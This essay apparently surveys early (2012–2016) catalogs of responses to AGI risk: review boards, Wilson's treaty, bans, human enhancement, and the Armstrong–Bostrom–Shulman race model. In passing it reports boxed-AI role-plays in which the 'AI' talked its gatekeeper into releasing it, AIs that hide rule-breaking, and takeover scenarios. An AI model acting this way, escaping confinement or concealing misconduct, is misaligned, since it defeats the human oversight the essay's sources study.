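# Early verdicts on regulation, relinquishment and human enhancement as responses to AGI risk, and what followed

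## What the catalogs of 2012–2016 were and how they graded each response

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains, including new ones, so a program that can only play chess does not count, however well it plays. The worry that such machines might escape human control is older than the computer. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines in a newspaper letter. By the early 2010s people had proposed dozens of remedies, including government review boards, sealed computers, and copies of human minds running as software. Between 2012 and 2016 a few authors gathered these proposals into surveys and maps, and graded them. Their catalogs record what people who took AGI seriously thought of laws, bans and human upgrades, years before governments began to write rules for advanced AI.

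Some of the responses try to change society rather than the machine. Regulation lets AI development continue under conditions such as review, licensing, testing or reporting. Relinquishment means permanently abandoning research or hardware that could lead to AGI. Enhancement raises human abilities through drugs, genetics, brain implants or uploading, so that people can keep up with AGI or control it. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means running a copy of a human brain's processes on a computer. Most other proposals are about how to confine the machine or build it to pursue the right goals.

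### The danger the authors had in mind

The largest of the catalogs is *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a 33-page survey with more than 300 references. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million or more people, and an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction. They mention job losses and the misuse of AGI by its owners, but focus on AGI that causes harm its makers did not intend.

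That outcome could come about slowly or suddenly. In the slow case, firms automate one job after another because machines cost less, AGIs make more and more of the decisions, and eventually nobody can remove them even if they stop obeying. In the sudden case, AGIs quickly become far more numerous or far more intelligent. Cheap hardware could cause this. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed about 10^16 operations a second, while estimates for the human brain ranged from 10^14 to 10^17, though the units do not convert exactly. By the time someone wrote the software for AGI, there might be enough machines to run thousands or millions of copies. AGIs could also design faster chips, run on them, and design the next generation sooner. Or an AGI could repeatedly improve its own software, using each gain to make the next, a process known as an intelligence explosion.

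Even without malice, an AGI that was indifferent to people might take what they need to live, because extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) gives the example of scientists who order a superintelligent machine to make all people happy. The machine could satisfy the order by killing everyone, since nobody unhappy would remain, by surgically fixing a smile on every face, or by giving everyone a daily cocktail of drugs. The "paradox" of the title is the fear that superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense.

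A takeoff is the rise of AGI from roughly human level to far beyond it. A soft takeoff is gradual enough for people to react and correct mistakes, and a hard one is not. Earlier writers called a takeoff hard only if it took months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy extended the term to a few years, because even that might be too short for society to respond. They also warned that a soft takeoff can turn hard. If human researchers are the bottleneck in AGI development, halving the human share of the work at most doubles the speed, but cutting it from half to one percent multiplies the speed by about fifty. (They give the figure as ninety-nine, which fits a starting point of all-human work.) The distinction between soft and hard matters because laws, treaties and gradual adjustment all need time.

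### A small field with few allies

The charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed the field in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) and put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford at about $1 million each. There were also a couple of newer organizations, and Elon Musk had donated $10 million for research grants in the area. Little else existed in the field. According to Yampolskiy, most of the earlier work had appeared on forums, blogs and personal websites. He credited it to "a few devoted enthusiasts" and wanted the subject to join mainstream science.

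In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American scholarly society for AI, reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, though it favored more research. Some philosophers objected to discussing AGI risk at all. Daniel Dennett called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime" that distracts from nearer threats, and Alfred Nordmann held that ethical concern is too scarce a resource to use on unlikely futures.

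The catalogs predate large language models, which are built on the transformer, a network design from 2017. Sotala and Yampolskiy's examples of AI acting beyond human supervision were automated trading, which had contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, and APACHE, a program whose medical advice doctors might come to follow without checking. For everything past that, they had to reason from economics, evolution and analogy. They did not know what an AGI would be made of, who would build it or when. Predictions of twenty to a hundred years were common in their circle, but they thought experts had been terrible at predicting AGI. They advised widening the error bars in both directions, so that nobody would feel sure AGI was near or far off.

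That advice was also the basis of their reply to anyone who preferred to do nothing. Ignoring the risk, they argued, requires a confident belief in at least one of four things: that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that no useful work can begin yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. (A few authors did hold the last view.) They compared AGI with asteroids, which people consider worth defending against even though a pessimistic estimate of one civilization-threatening impact per hundred thousand years gives a chance of only about 0.1 percent per century. AGI within a century seemed much more likely than that. The comparison justifies studying the problem, which was all they used it for at that point, but it doesn't show whether to regulate or ban anything.

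### How the catalogs sort and grade

Yampolskiy presented the earliest of the catalogs as a conference paper in 2011. It sorts proposals into five categories: preventing development, restricting deployment, incorporating machines into society, having machines monitor themselves, and a mixed group of "indirect" solutions. He judges each proposal by whether people can carry it out and whether it would work if they did.

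Yampolskiy often rated a response's feasibility and its usefulness differently. Teaching machines to respect law and property would be straightforward, but he doubted it would be useful, because even a slightly intelligent machine would find the loopholes as people do. A machine with a lasting built-in desire to treat humanity well would very likely solve the problem, but nobody knew how to make one. Confinement would be extremely difficult but might still buy time, much as prisons improve public safety although some inmates escape. There was a little evidence of the difficulty from five role-play sessions over text chat, in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence and persuaded the human gatekeeper to release it in three. The sessions are weak evidence about real machines, but they did a lot to discredit confinement.

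Yampolskiy judged bans infeasible and a short-term solution at best. He listed merging people with machines among the indirect solutions, alongside the hope that machines will need us for some reason. It was the only approach he marked both feasible and likely to work, though he was thinking more of brain implants than of uploading when he called it feasible. But he also warned of a Pyrrhic victory, in which people lose their own humanity while defending humankind.

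The survey took longer to appear and went through several versions. In November 2012 Sotala, Yampolskiy and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (soon renamed MIRI), posted a draft for a week of public comment. They wanted to cover every major proposal, and reported that they had met nobody, themselves included, who knew them all. In July 2013 MIRI issued the text as a technical report, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013), *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, and announced it as the first comprehensive survey of the field. Muehlhauser was no longer an author. The journal version came out in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, on December 19, 2014, too early to take proper account of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year. A last version became a chapter of *The Technological Singularity*, edited by Callaghan, Miller and colleagues (2017).

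Sotala and Yampolskiy sort proposals into three kinds. Societal proposals act on people and institutions. External constraints restrict an AGI from outside, for example by confining it to a sealed computer. Internal constraints are part of the AGI's design. Each group of proposals ends with a short passage headed "our view". There is no scoring scale, so readers have to infer the grade from the wording, which ranges from general support to a flat statement that an approach is not viable.

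The survey's heading "regulate research" covers more than regulation. It includes review boards and international surveillance, but also public money for safety research. One funding proposal came from the legal scholar John McGinnis, who thought governments should fund safe AGI and should not try to regulate AGI at all. "Relinquish technology" is narrower and has only two entries, outlawing AGI and restricting hardware.

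Alexey Turchin, a researcher in Moscow, began the AGI Safety Solutions Map of 2015 as an illustration of the survey, but he then added to the survey's three main divisions. His additions were safe AI built with the help of other AI, solutions that combine several layers of protection, and a "meta" level of requirements that any theory of AI safety must meet. The map also separates simple solutions whose method is already known, such as "Do not create any AI", from complex ones that need long research and new mathematics. Turchin thought most simple solutions were weak but easy to apply, and that complex ones could be much stronger if anyone finished them in time.

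Some of the additions were new ideas. One, which Turchin credits to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is to catch an AI as it begins dangerous self-improvement. A system that has just risen from the equivalent of an IQ of 50 to 90 may already be visibly breaking rules but not yet be clever enough to hide it, so someone can switch it off then. Turchin conceded that this fails when a goal becomes harmful only at scale, such as making paperclips, which is safe at a thousand but not at 10^20.

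Turchin's map is the only catalog with explicit grades, which are easy to misread. "May be" meant a roughly 1 percent chance of working, and "marginal" meant a stopgap. Four years later, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) categorized the responses differently.

A shorter list starts from arithmetic. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, supposes that every AI project carries some risk of a disastrous takeoff. If the risk per project is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially. At 1 percent per project, humanity has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred projects and less than 1 percent of getting through five hundred. Making each project somewhat safer therefore only slows the decline, and something has to end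 the period of risk altogether. Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford, found four classes of strategy that plausibly could:

- international coordination;
- a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own to end the danger;
- a project that uses powerful AI under its own control to the same end;
- some other decisive technological advantage.

A year earlier, Dewey had been more modest in slides for a talk, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014). The slides listed safety engineering, regulation, and "radical solutions" such as extreme surveillance as options. Dewey thought that planning and carrying out a complete solution was "probably too hard", and advised acting step by step to leave future people better informed, better coordinated and with more safety knowledge. Dewey's model was climate science, and the process might take tens to hundreds of years.

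These works are not fully independent. Yampolskiy wrote one catalog and co-wrote the next, and Turchin started from the survey, so where they agree, the agreement is closer to one repeated opinion than to three separate findings. When Sotala and colleagues announced the survey's draft, they said their comments came from roughly the point of view of the Singularity Institute, whose work was technical safety research. One would therefore expect them to prefer such research. Their favorable comments on regulation are more informative because they had no such stake in it.

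### The verdicts side by side

| Response | Yampolskiy, 2012 | Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013–2015 | Turchin's map, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | No category of its own; legal controls on the machines are easy to set up but of doubtful use | Generally supportive; the best method is unclear and the practical hurdles may defeat it | "Marginal" |
| Relinquishment | Highly unlikely to become law; a short-term solution at best | Not viable | "Do not create any AI" counts as a simple solution, a type Turchin thought mostly weak |
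| Enhancement | Feasible and likely to work, but perhaps a Pyrrhic victory | Uploading may be a useful tool and could buy time; probably not sufficient alone | "Marginal", though AI built from human minds is "promising" |
| Research into safe AGI | Built-in friendliness very likely to work if done correctly; nobody knows how | The primary solution | Complex designs potentially much stronger, but perhaps too late |

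In the main survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy dismissed only one of the three societal responses in the table, relinquishment. Their introduction lists the proposals they consider most promising for the medium term, starting with regulation and merging with machines, followed by three technical measures. By the 2017 chapter they had moved both from the medium term to the short term and still counted them among the promising options. The common summary of this literature, that early authors rejected regulation, bans and human enhancement and chose technical research, is therefore wrong for the main survey.

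Their support for regulation and enhancement was qualified, and their conclusion is less favorable to both than their introduction. The conclusion still treats technical measures as promising, but says regulation and enhancement "could also help to somewhat reduce AGI risk". They call themselves supportive of regulation and, in the same sentence, admit that practical hurdles might make it infeasible. This suggests that they wanted regulation more than they expected it to happen.

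The catalogs differ more on enhancement than on regulation. In 2012 Yampolskiy thought merging with machines would probably work but disliked what it might do to people. Writing with Sotala, he placed his hopes on uploading, mostly as a way to gain time. Turchin graded enhancement as a stopgap but thought well of using human minds as the material for an AI. The two approaches may use much the same technology, but enhancement is meant to help people compete with AGI, while Turchin's alternative makes a human mind the AGI, or a large part of it, so that it brings human values with it.

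### Why safety research came first

In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy sided with those who wanted to fund research into safe AGI "as the primary solution". For the medium term they had in mind confinement, "Oracle" AIs that only answer questions, and motivational weaknesses, which are goals chosen to make an AGI easy to control, such as goals it can easily satisfy. For the long term they put most hope in value learning, in which an AGI works out what people value and interprets it as they would wish. Their fallback was an architecture copied from the human mind, which would probably be easier to build but less reliable. They also wanted formal verification, so that an AGI rewriting its own code could prove that the new version would keep the old goals.

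Yampolskiy alone had been less willing to choose. He called for extensive research into many approaches, including ones with a small chance of success, as long as they added no serious danger of their own. After cataloging dozens of proposals, he concluded that the search was only beginning.

The main reason for the preference is that a solution has to ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe from the start or unable to do great harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy say this condition is frequently forgotten. It is another form of Dewey's arithmetic, and most responses struggle to meet it. A law in one country does not bind developers in others, and a careful laboratory that seals off its own computer does nothing about a careless one elsewhere. Proposals to fit AGIs into society through law and trade need someone to restrain the AGIs that refuse to cooperate. Once AGIs hold great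 power, people and simple programs cannot restrain them. Only other AGIs that already have acceptable values could, so these proposals also depend on safe AGI.

Two further considerations supported the same conclusion. Integrating AGIs into society can work only in a soft takeoff, whereas the right design might turn out well even in a hard one. Early research might also show that whole classes of AGI design are fundamentally unsafe before companies invest heavily in them. The work could also take a long time. Value learning alone might need economists, mathematicians and philosophers as well as computer scientists, and nobody could say how much progress would be enough.

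Safety research has to meet the same condition, because a published design for safe AGI protects nobody from a developer who ignores it. Sotala and Yampolskiy conceded that their own preferred medium-term proposals would not stop other people from building something dangerous, but they hoped that even skeptical teams would use confinement software if it were cheap and ready-made. Yudkowsky argued that the first superintelligent system, if friendly, would be powerful enough to prevent any rivals from emerging. Dewey's sovereign AI belongs to the same line of thought. Their approach suits a hard takeoff with a single winner. In a soft takeoff, with many developers and many AGIs, regulation is still needed to make careless developers adopt the safe design.

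## Regulation in 2012–2016: why it was supported and expected to fail

People who wanted rules for AGI research mostly borrowed them from other fields. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, proposed review boards like those that have overseen university experiments in the medical and social sciences since the 1970s. Those boards have critics and limited enforcement power, but they have managed to control how researchers experiment. On the AI boards, experts would read each research proposal and decide whether it was narrow AI, such as mail sorting or spellchecking, or might lead to AGI. Narrow work could go ahead. For the rest, the board could impose anything from supervision or funding limits to a complete ban. Yampolskiy and Fox considered AGI research without careful safety design unethical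 because it put the whole human species at risk. They also worried that an AGI modeled on the human mind might feel pain, which would make many experiments on it wrong as well.

The American judge Richard Posner wanted a similar check in federal law. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he proposed a catastrophic-risk board to review research projects in dangerous areas of science and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Posner did not think AGI was urgent, though, and advised gathering more information about it first.

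Neither kind of board could do much about work abroad. Grant Wilson, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed a treaty to cover such work in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*. Sotala and Yampolskiy called it possibly the most detailed plan for regulating AGI so far. The treaty would put AI under the same rules as bioengineering and nanotechnology, partly because the three fields seemed likely to merge, although Wilson thought only bioengineering looked immediately dangerous.

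The treaty would set up a body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society. If the body found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, every member state would have to regulate it, or prohibit it until researchers understood the risk better. Anyone who wanted to continue working on the technology would have to rebut the concern. If nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, the body could still demand precautions against the worst case, provided the cost was modest. Wilson's example was a fail-safe in any superintelligent AI with control over weapons.

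Wilson also proposed ways to enforce a treaty. Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would register internationally, announce certain activities in advance and open their records to inspectors. States would limit the number of such laboratories to what the authorities could oversee. Governments could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Wilson and Seth Baum leaned toward creating a new international body to host the treaty, since AI seemed to fall outside the mandate of the United Nations Environment Programme.

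Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at MIRI, discussed the calls to slow the field by regulation in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe his proposals, machine intelligences could serve as treaty inspectors. A government could let such a machine see all its secrets if the machine was able to report only violations of the treaty, a guarantee no human inspector could give. Less advanced AI could also search surveillance data for signs of secret projects. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman thought that closely cooperating groups of uploaded minds might help solve problems of global coordination, but might also override human values. According to Yampolskiy, Goertzel went further and proposed a "Singularity Steward", an AI that would monitor the whole world and prevent anyone from developing a technology that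 threatened humanity. All these plans depend on having a trustworthy AI first.

Most other calls for regulation were less specific. Bill Hibbard wanted international rules to make AGIs value people's long-term well-being, and James Hughes wanted state agencies and global cooperation like those already in place for other technologies.

In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) proposed that government fund safe AI instead of regulating the field, using grants modeled on those of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and had suitable safeguards. The program would start small and grow if it worked. McGinnis preferred grants because the government did not know enough to write clear requirements for a safe AI, or even to describe the finished product well enough to offer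 a prize for it. If the publicly funded AI stayed ahead in computing power, it could help guard against more dangerous kinds. McGinnis thought an AI's indifference to human welfare was fairly easy to fix, because programmers could make it weigh human values in its decisions, but Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this was the hard part.

Others looked for alternatives to regulation. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested a fund that would back safety teams the way a venture capitalist backs companies, and drop those that made no significant progress. Goertzel and Joel Pitt preferred to develop AGI as open-source software, which anyone can inspect.

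Review boards and grants can both serve a policy that its supporters called differential intellectual progress, which aims for work that reduces risk to advance faster than work that increases it. People often cannot tell which kind of work a project is. Better computer networks would give a hostile AGI more machines to seize, but they might also be harder to attack. Yudkowsky thought AGI development was dangerous until someone had solved the philosophical problems of safe design. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to invest in AGI early, while the hardware was still primitive enough to keep progress gradual. Even a board that cared only about safety would have to choose between these views before approving any project.

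### Getting every country in and checking on it

A rule that applies in only some countries may just move the work elsewhere. Wilson recalled Richard Seed, an American physicist who hoped to be the first to clone a human and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that with AGI, a single nation's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe, and they noted that countries had found it very difficult to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change. Even the modest treaties that Wilson examined had gaps. Only 29 of the 47 members of the Council of Europe had signed its convention on human rights and biomedicine, which restricts the genetic engineering of people.

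McGinnis added that partial agreement could do harm. If the United States held back, rogue states would gain more from AI and so have more reason to develop it. Because computing was so central to military power, he wrote, regulating AI research would mean "empowering the worst nations on earth".

Shulman replied that AGI would be so destabilizing that world leaders might cooperate more than usual. Mark Gubrud, who introduced the term AGI, expected the opposite, because automation could make countries more self-reliant and so less interested in cooperating. There was little evidence for either prediction. Past treaties suggest that universal agreement is rare, but a treaty on AGI would only need the countries that could build it, and in 2012 nobody knew how many that would be.

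Even if every country signed a treaty, some might cheat. McGinnis argued that international institutions were already unable to verify a treaty on nuclear weapons, and that verifying one on AI would be far harder. A nuclear bomb takes large installations and more money than most non-state groups can raise, and there are few ways to make one. There are many possible routes to AI, and it "can be done in a garage". The economist James Miller argued that every nation might be better off if all of them obeyed a treaty, but that most could end up violating it if secret programs are easy to run.

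Sotala and Yampolskiy partly answered this objection by noting that cutting-edge technology usually requires major investment, which governments might notice without elaborate surveillance. The objection that AI research can be done in a garage applies to the field in general, but enforcing a treaty requires catching only the projects closest to AGI. A student could test an idea at home and still need an enormous computer to turn it into something dangerous. Chip factories are also hard to hide, though writers discussed them mainly in connection with giving up hardware. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much money and equipment AGI would take, which Sotala and Yampolskiy could not know. Later treaty proposals assume that it takes a lot. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025)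 proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training.

If AGI turned out to be cheap to build, enforcement would require mass surveillance. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought voters would not accept surveillance for the sake of AGI alone, but that it might be introduced for other reasons and then help enforce AGI regulation. Mark Walker warned that people would widely sabotage any system that violated their privacy too much, and proposed that cameras automatically edit out private details. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that this could not be done well, because researchers had repeatedly identified people from supposedly anonymous data.

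### Defining AGI and keeping up with it

Goertzel and Pitt pointed out that there is no clear line between narrow AI and AGI, and that attempts to draw one had failed. This is a problem for the review boards Yampolskiy and Fox proposed, which would have to classify every proposal as one or the other. A spellchecker is clearly harmless, but a better method for learning from text might improve spellcheckers this year and become part of an AGI later. McGinnis likewise noted that researchers themselves have difficulty predicting which discoveries will matter in the long run.

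Goertzel and Pitt concluded that governments were unlikely to regulate AGI over speculative, distant risks, because it was vaguely defined, had obvious economic benefits and was likely to spread into many industries. The vague definition is also a political problem, since an official who cannot say exactly what a rule covers will struggle to defend it against firms that can specify its costs.

Under Wilson's treaty, experts would judge whether a line of work gives reasonable grounds for concern, which they could do without deciding whether the result counts as AGI. But they would still need some way to assess the danger. In bioengineering, they could ask how contagious a virus was and whether a vaccine existed. AI had no comparable measurements at the time.

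Law also tends to arrive after the technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected no AGI regulation in the near future because mainstream academics did not take the threat seriously. They did expect more rules for particular uses of AI, such as high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares faster than people can follow. There were already calls to regulate it. Such rules would probably not extend to basic research, where AGI would come from. A decade later, the law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argued that existing initiatives dealt with matters such as consumer safety and privacy but did not address the existential threat.

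Wilson had tried to plan for this delay. The treaty would be flexible enough to cover new technologies without being renegotiated, and member states could approve changes by vote. The model was the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and allows two-thirds of the voting parties to tighten limits on harmful chemicals. That could make later responses to new dangers faster than the first, but states would still have to negotiate the original treaty.

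### The people under the rules

Regulation also needs support from the people it regulates. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that if developers think fears about AGI are overblown and treat the rules as a nuisance, they may follow the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. Supporters of regulation would therefore have to convince the much larger number of people who work in AI and related fields, as well as governments.

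Yampolskiy and Fox had an encouraging precedent in the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists drew up rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. The rules set safety standards for laboratories and prohibited some experiments, such as cloning pathogens. Scientists could have gained an advantage by breaking the rules, but the profession had largely followed them for decades. However, the biologists had written the rules themselves and already believed in the danger. Most AI researchers in 2012 did not believe AGI was dangerous, so the example shows how they might act once persuaded but is little help in persuading them.

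Wilson trusted scientists less. People who assess the risks of their own work may want profits, a breakthrough, or a lead over a competing group. Wilson cited the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where the laboratory's own scientists assessed the danger and outsiders failed to obtain meaningful oversight. The accelerator caused no catastrophe, but Wilson objected to who had made the judgment. Wilson proposed copying the legal profession. American lawyers must belong to a bar association, which punishes misconduct and requires members to report one another. Scientists in dangerous fields would have similar organizations, and the treaty's experts would set the standards. This might work even if some members privately disagreed with the rules, but probably not if most did.

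Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that interest groups strongly influence legislation, and that many would have an economic reason to speed AGI up or to hold it back. A law might therefore pass but be too weak to matter, or it could protect established companies from new competitors without making anyone safer. Wilson proposed seats for civil society among the experts and a period of public comment before major decisions. Those measures give the public a voice, but companies can comment too, and they usually have more staff to do it. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested no remedy and called the success of regulation uncertain.

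### Waiting for an "AGI Sputnik"

Goertzel and Pitt thought governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI evident to politicians and the public. The name refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which alarmed the United States into a large effort in space. Acting after an AGI Sputnik might be too late, because full human-level AGI could follow soon, while a new kind of arms control treaty would take considerably longer to negotiate.

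How serious this problem is depends on the speed of the takeoff and how early the warning comes. Ordinary diplomacy might be enough if dangerous AGI came twenty years after the first convincing demonstration, but if it came after two, governments would need a treaty almost ready to sign. They could prepare the institutions beforehand, as Wilson wanted, but if Goertzel and Pitt were right about politicians, few would make that effort before the shock. Sputnik is also a discouraging example, because its immediate effect was a race.

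### The race to be first

Sotala and Yampolskiy cite several authors, among them Miller and McGinnis, who feared that regulation could provoke such a race. The first country to develop AGI might gain an immense economic and military advantage. If one country limits its research, others have a chance to overtake it and more reason to hurry. Miller suggested that a losing nation might launch a nuclear first strike to stop its rival, accepting the loss of most of its own population in return. Companies could race as well. Each developer might take a risk because somebody else would take it otherwise, and this reasoning becomes stronger as the number of developers grows.

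Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first AI, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. The model uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. It takes a random value between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
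- *µ* (mu) sets how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *µ* is small, a team gains a lot by cutting corners.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

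Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research, since groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. In equilibrium all teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has now added *ε* to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at

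*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, cutting safety never pays and every team chooses complete safety.

If two teams have the highest enmity, *e* = 1, and *µ* = 1, each chooses *s* = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, *s* falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. All five would prefer a safer race, but any team that became more careful by itself would mostly help its rivals win.

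Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when all teams know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of skill (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
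| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger always falls when there is less enmity between teams or when skill matters more. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

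Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When the teams know everyone's capability, the strongest always wins, but it has to cut its safety if a rival is close behind. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other values, as the table shows.

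Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, and merging teams into joint projects. Teams that trusted each other could also agree to a higher level of safety than the model's equilibrium. A treaty could serve these aims. Inspections are harder to reconcile with the model, because laboratories might learn from Wilson's registers and open records how close their rivals were. In the model, that knowledge increases the danger unless the treaty also enforces a level of safety. Shulman's machine inspectors would fit the model better because they would report only violations. But Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can hinder trust, and so agreement.

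The model is not based on data. Nobody had measured *µ* or *e*, so the 80 percent figure for five hostile teams illustrates how competition works and is not a forecast. The model assumes that the first AI is so powerful that only the winner's precautions matter, that every team feels the same enmity toward every other, that a given cut in safety always buys the same amount of speed, and that teams settle immediately into the equilibrium. It includes no customers who might refuse an unsafe product, and no regulator. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that others could refine the model in many ways, but thought the simple form was enough for useful insights. It supports the claim that competition can make careful people behave recklessly, but does not show how strong the effect would be for real laboratories. The journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), appeared in *AI & Society*.

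### Why the survey backed regulation anyway

Sotala and Yampolskiy set out nearly all these objections but still supported regulation. They argued that countries had successfully regulated many other technologies by international agreement, and that an AGI arms race seemed "one of the worst possible scenarios" and should be avoided if at all possible.

They did not say which technologies they meant. In his earlier catalog, Yampolskiy had mentioned the 1972 convention on biological weapons, the 1993 convention on chemical weapons, and bans on human cloning research. These show that governments can agree to give up something dangerous, but they are less convincing as models for AGI, because an army can do without nerve gas much more easily than an economy can do without better software. Wilson thought the existing treaties, including the one on biological weapons, were inadequate even for bioengineering.

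The argument from the arms race is stronger. If a race would be disastrous, then even a small chance of preventing one is worth a good deal of effort, and someone can support regulation while expecting it to fail. Sotala and Yampolskiy took roughly this position. The reasoning holds as long as a failed attempt leaves the world no worse off, but McGinnis and Miller thought it would leave the world worse off. Their objection applies most strongly to one country restraining itself while its rivals do not, and much less to an agreement that includes the main rivals or to public funding for safety research. Sotala and Yampolskiy left open which approach would be most effective, so their support did not commit them to the kinds of regulation most likely to backfire.

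### Lawyers and officials in 2016

By the middle of the decade, lawyers outside the AGI field had begun to ask the same questions. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015, revised for publication in 2016) argued that AI presents both practical and conceptual challenges for the legal system. An IEET commentary sorts his case into three arguments, about definition, control after the event and control beforehand.

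Scherer argued, much as Goertzel and Pitt had, that AI has no agreed definition for a statute to use. After an accident, courts would have trouble assigning blame, because an AI may act in ways its designers could not foresee and its owners could not prevent. Regulators would have trouble finding AI projects before an accident, because people can develop AI without large visible facilities, in scattered places, from parts that others made for different purposes. Outsiders may also be unable to see how the result works. McGinnis and Miller had said much of this about AGI, but Scherer applied it to systems that companies were already selling.

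Scherer compared what legislatures, agencies and courts could each do well, and proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would face limited liability for harm, while those who sold uncertified ones would face strict liability, meaning that victims would not have to prove negligence. Nobody would need the agency's permission to build anything, but unsafe products would be more expensive to sell. This approach works much better for ordinary accidents, after which a company still exists and can pay, than for catastrophic risk, since nobody can collect damages after a large enough disaster.

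In September 2016 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project based at Stanford University, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Its panel of academics and industry researchers found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They thought it was misguided to regulate AI in general, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly from one use to another. But they wanted governments to hire more people who understood the technology and to support research on its security and social effects.

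The White House consulted widely before taking a position. Ryan Calo, a law professor who helped organize a public workshop in May 2016, told MIT Technology Review (2016) that the idea was not for government "to step in and regulate AI", and that it had other means of influence, such as its purchasing power and coordination among its agencies. The report that followed in October, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, recorded a general view among people who had sent in comments that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time, and that regulators should adapt existing rules for products such as cars and aircraft.

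On general AI, the White House report agreed with private-sector experts that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. It said the best preparation was to deal with the safety, security and privacy problems that AI already caused, and to fund research on the longer term. It also recommended that officials watch for technical milestones in the United States and abroad, and that companies keep the government informed of their progress. These recommendations might have helped officials recognize an AGI Sputnik, but they included no plan for a treaty afterward.

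## Relinquishment up to 2016: why a permanent ban was ruled out

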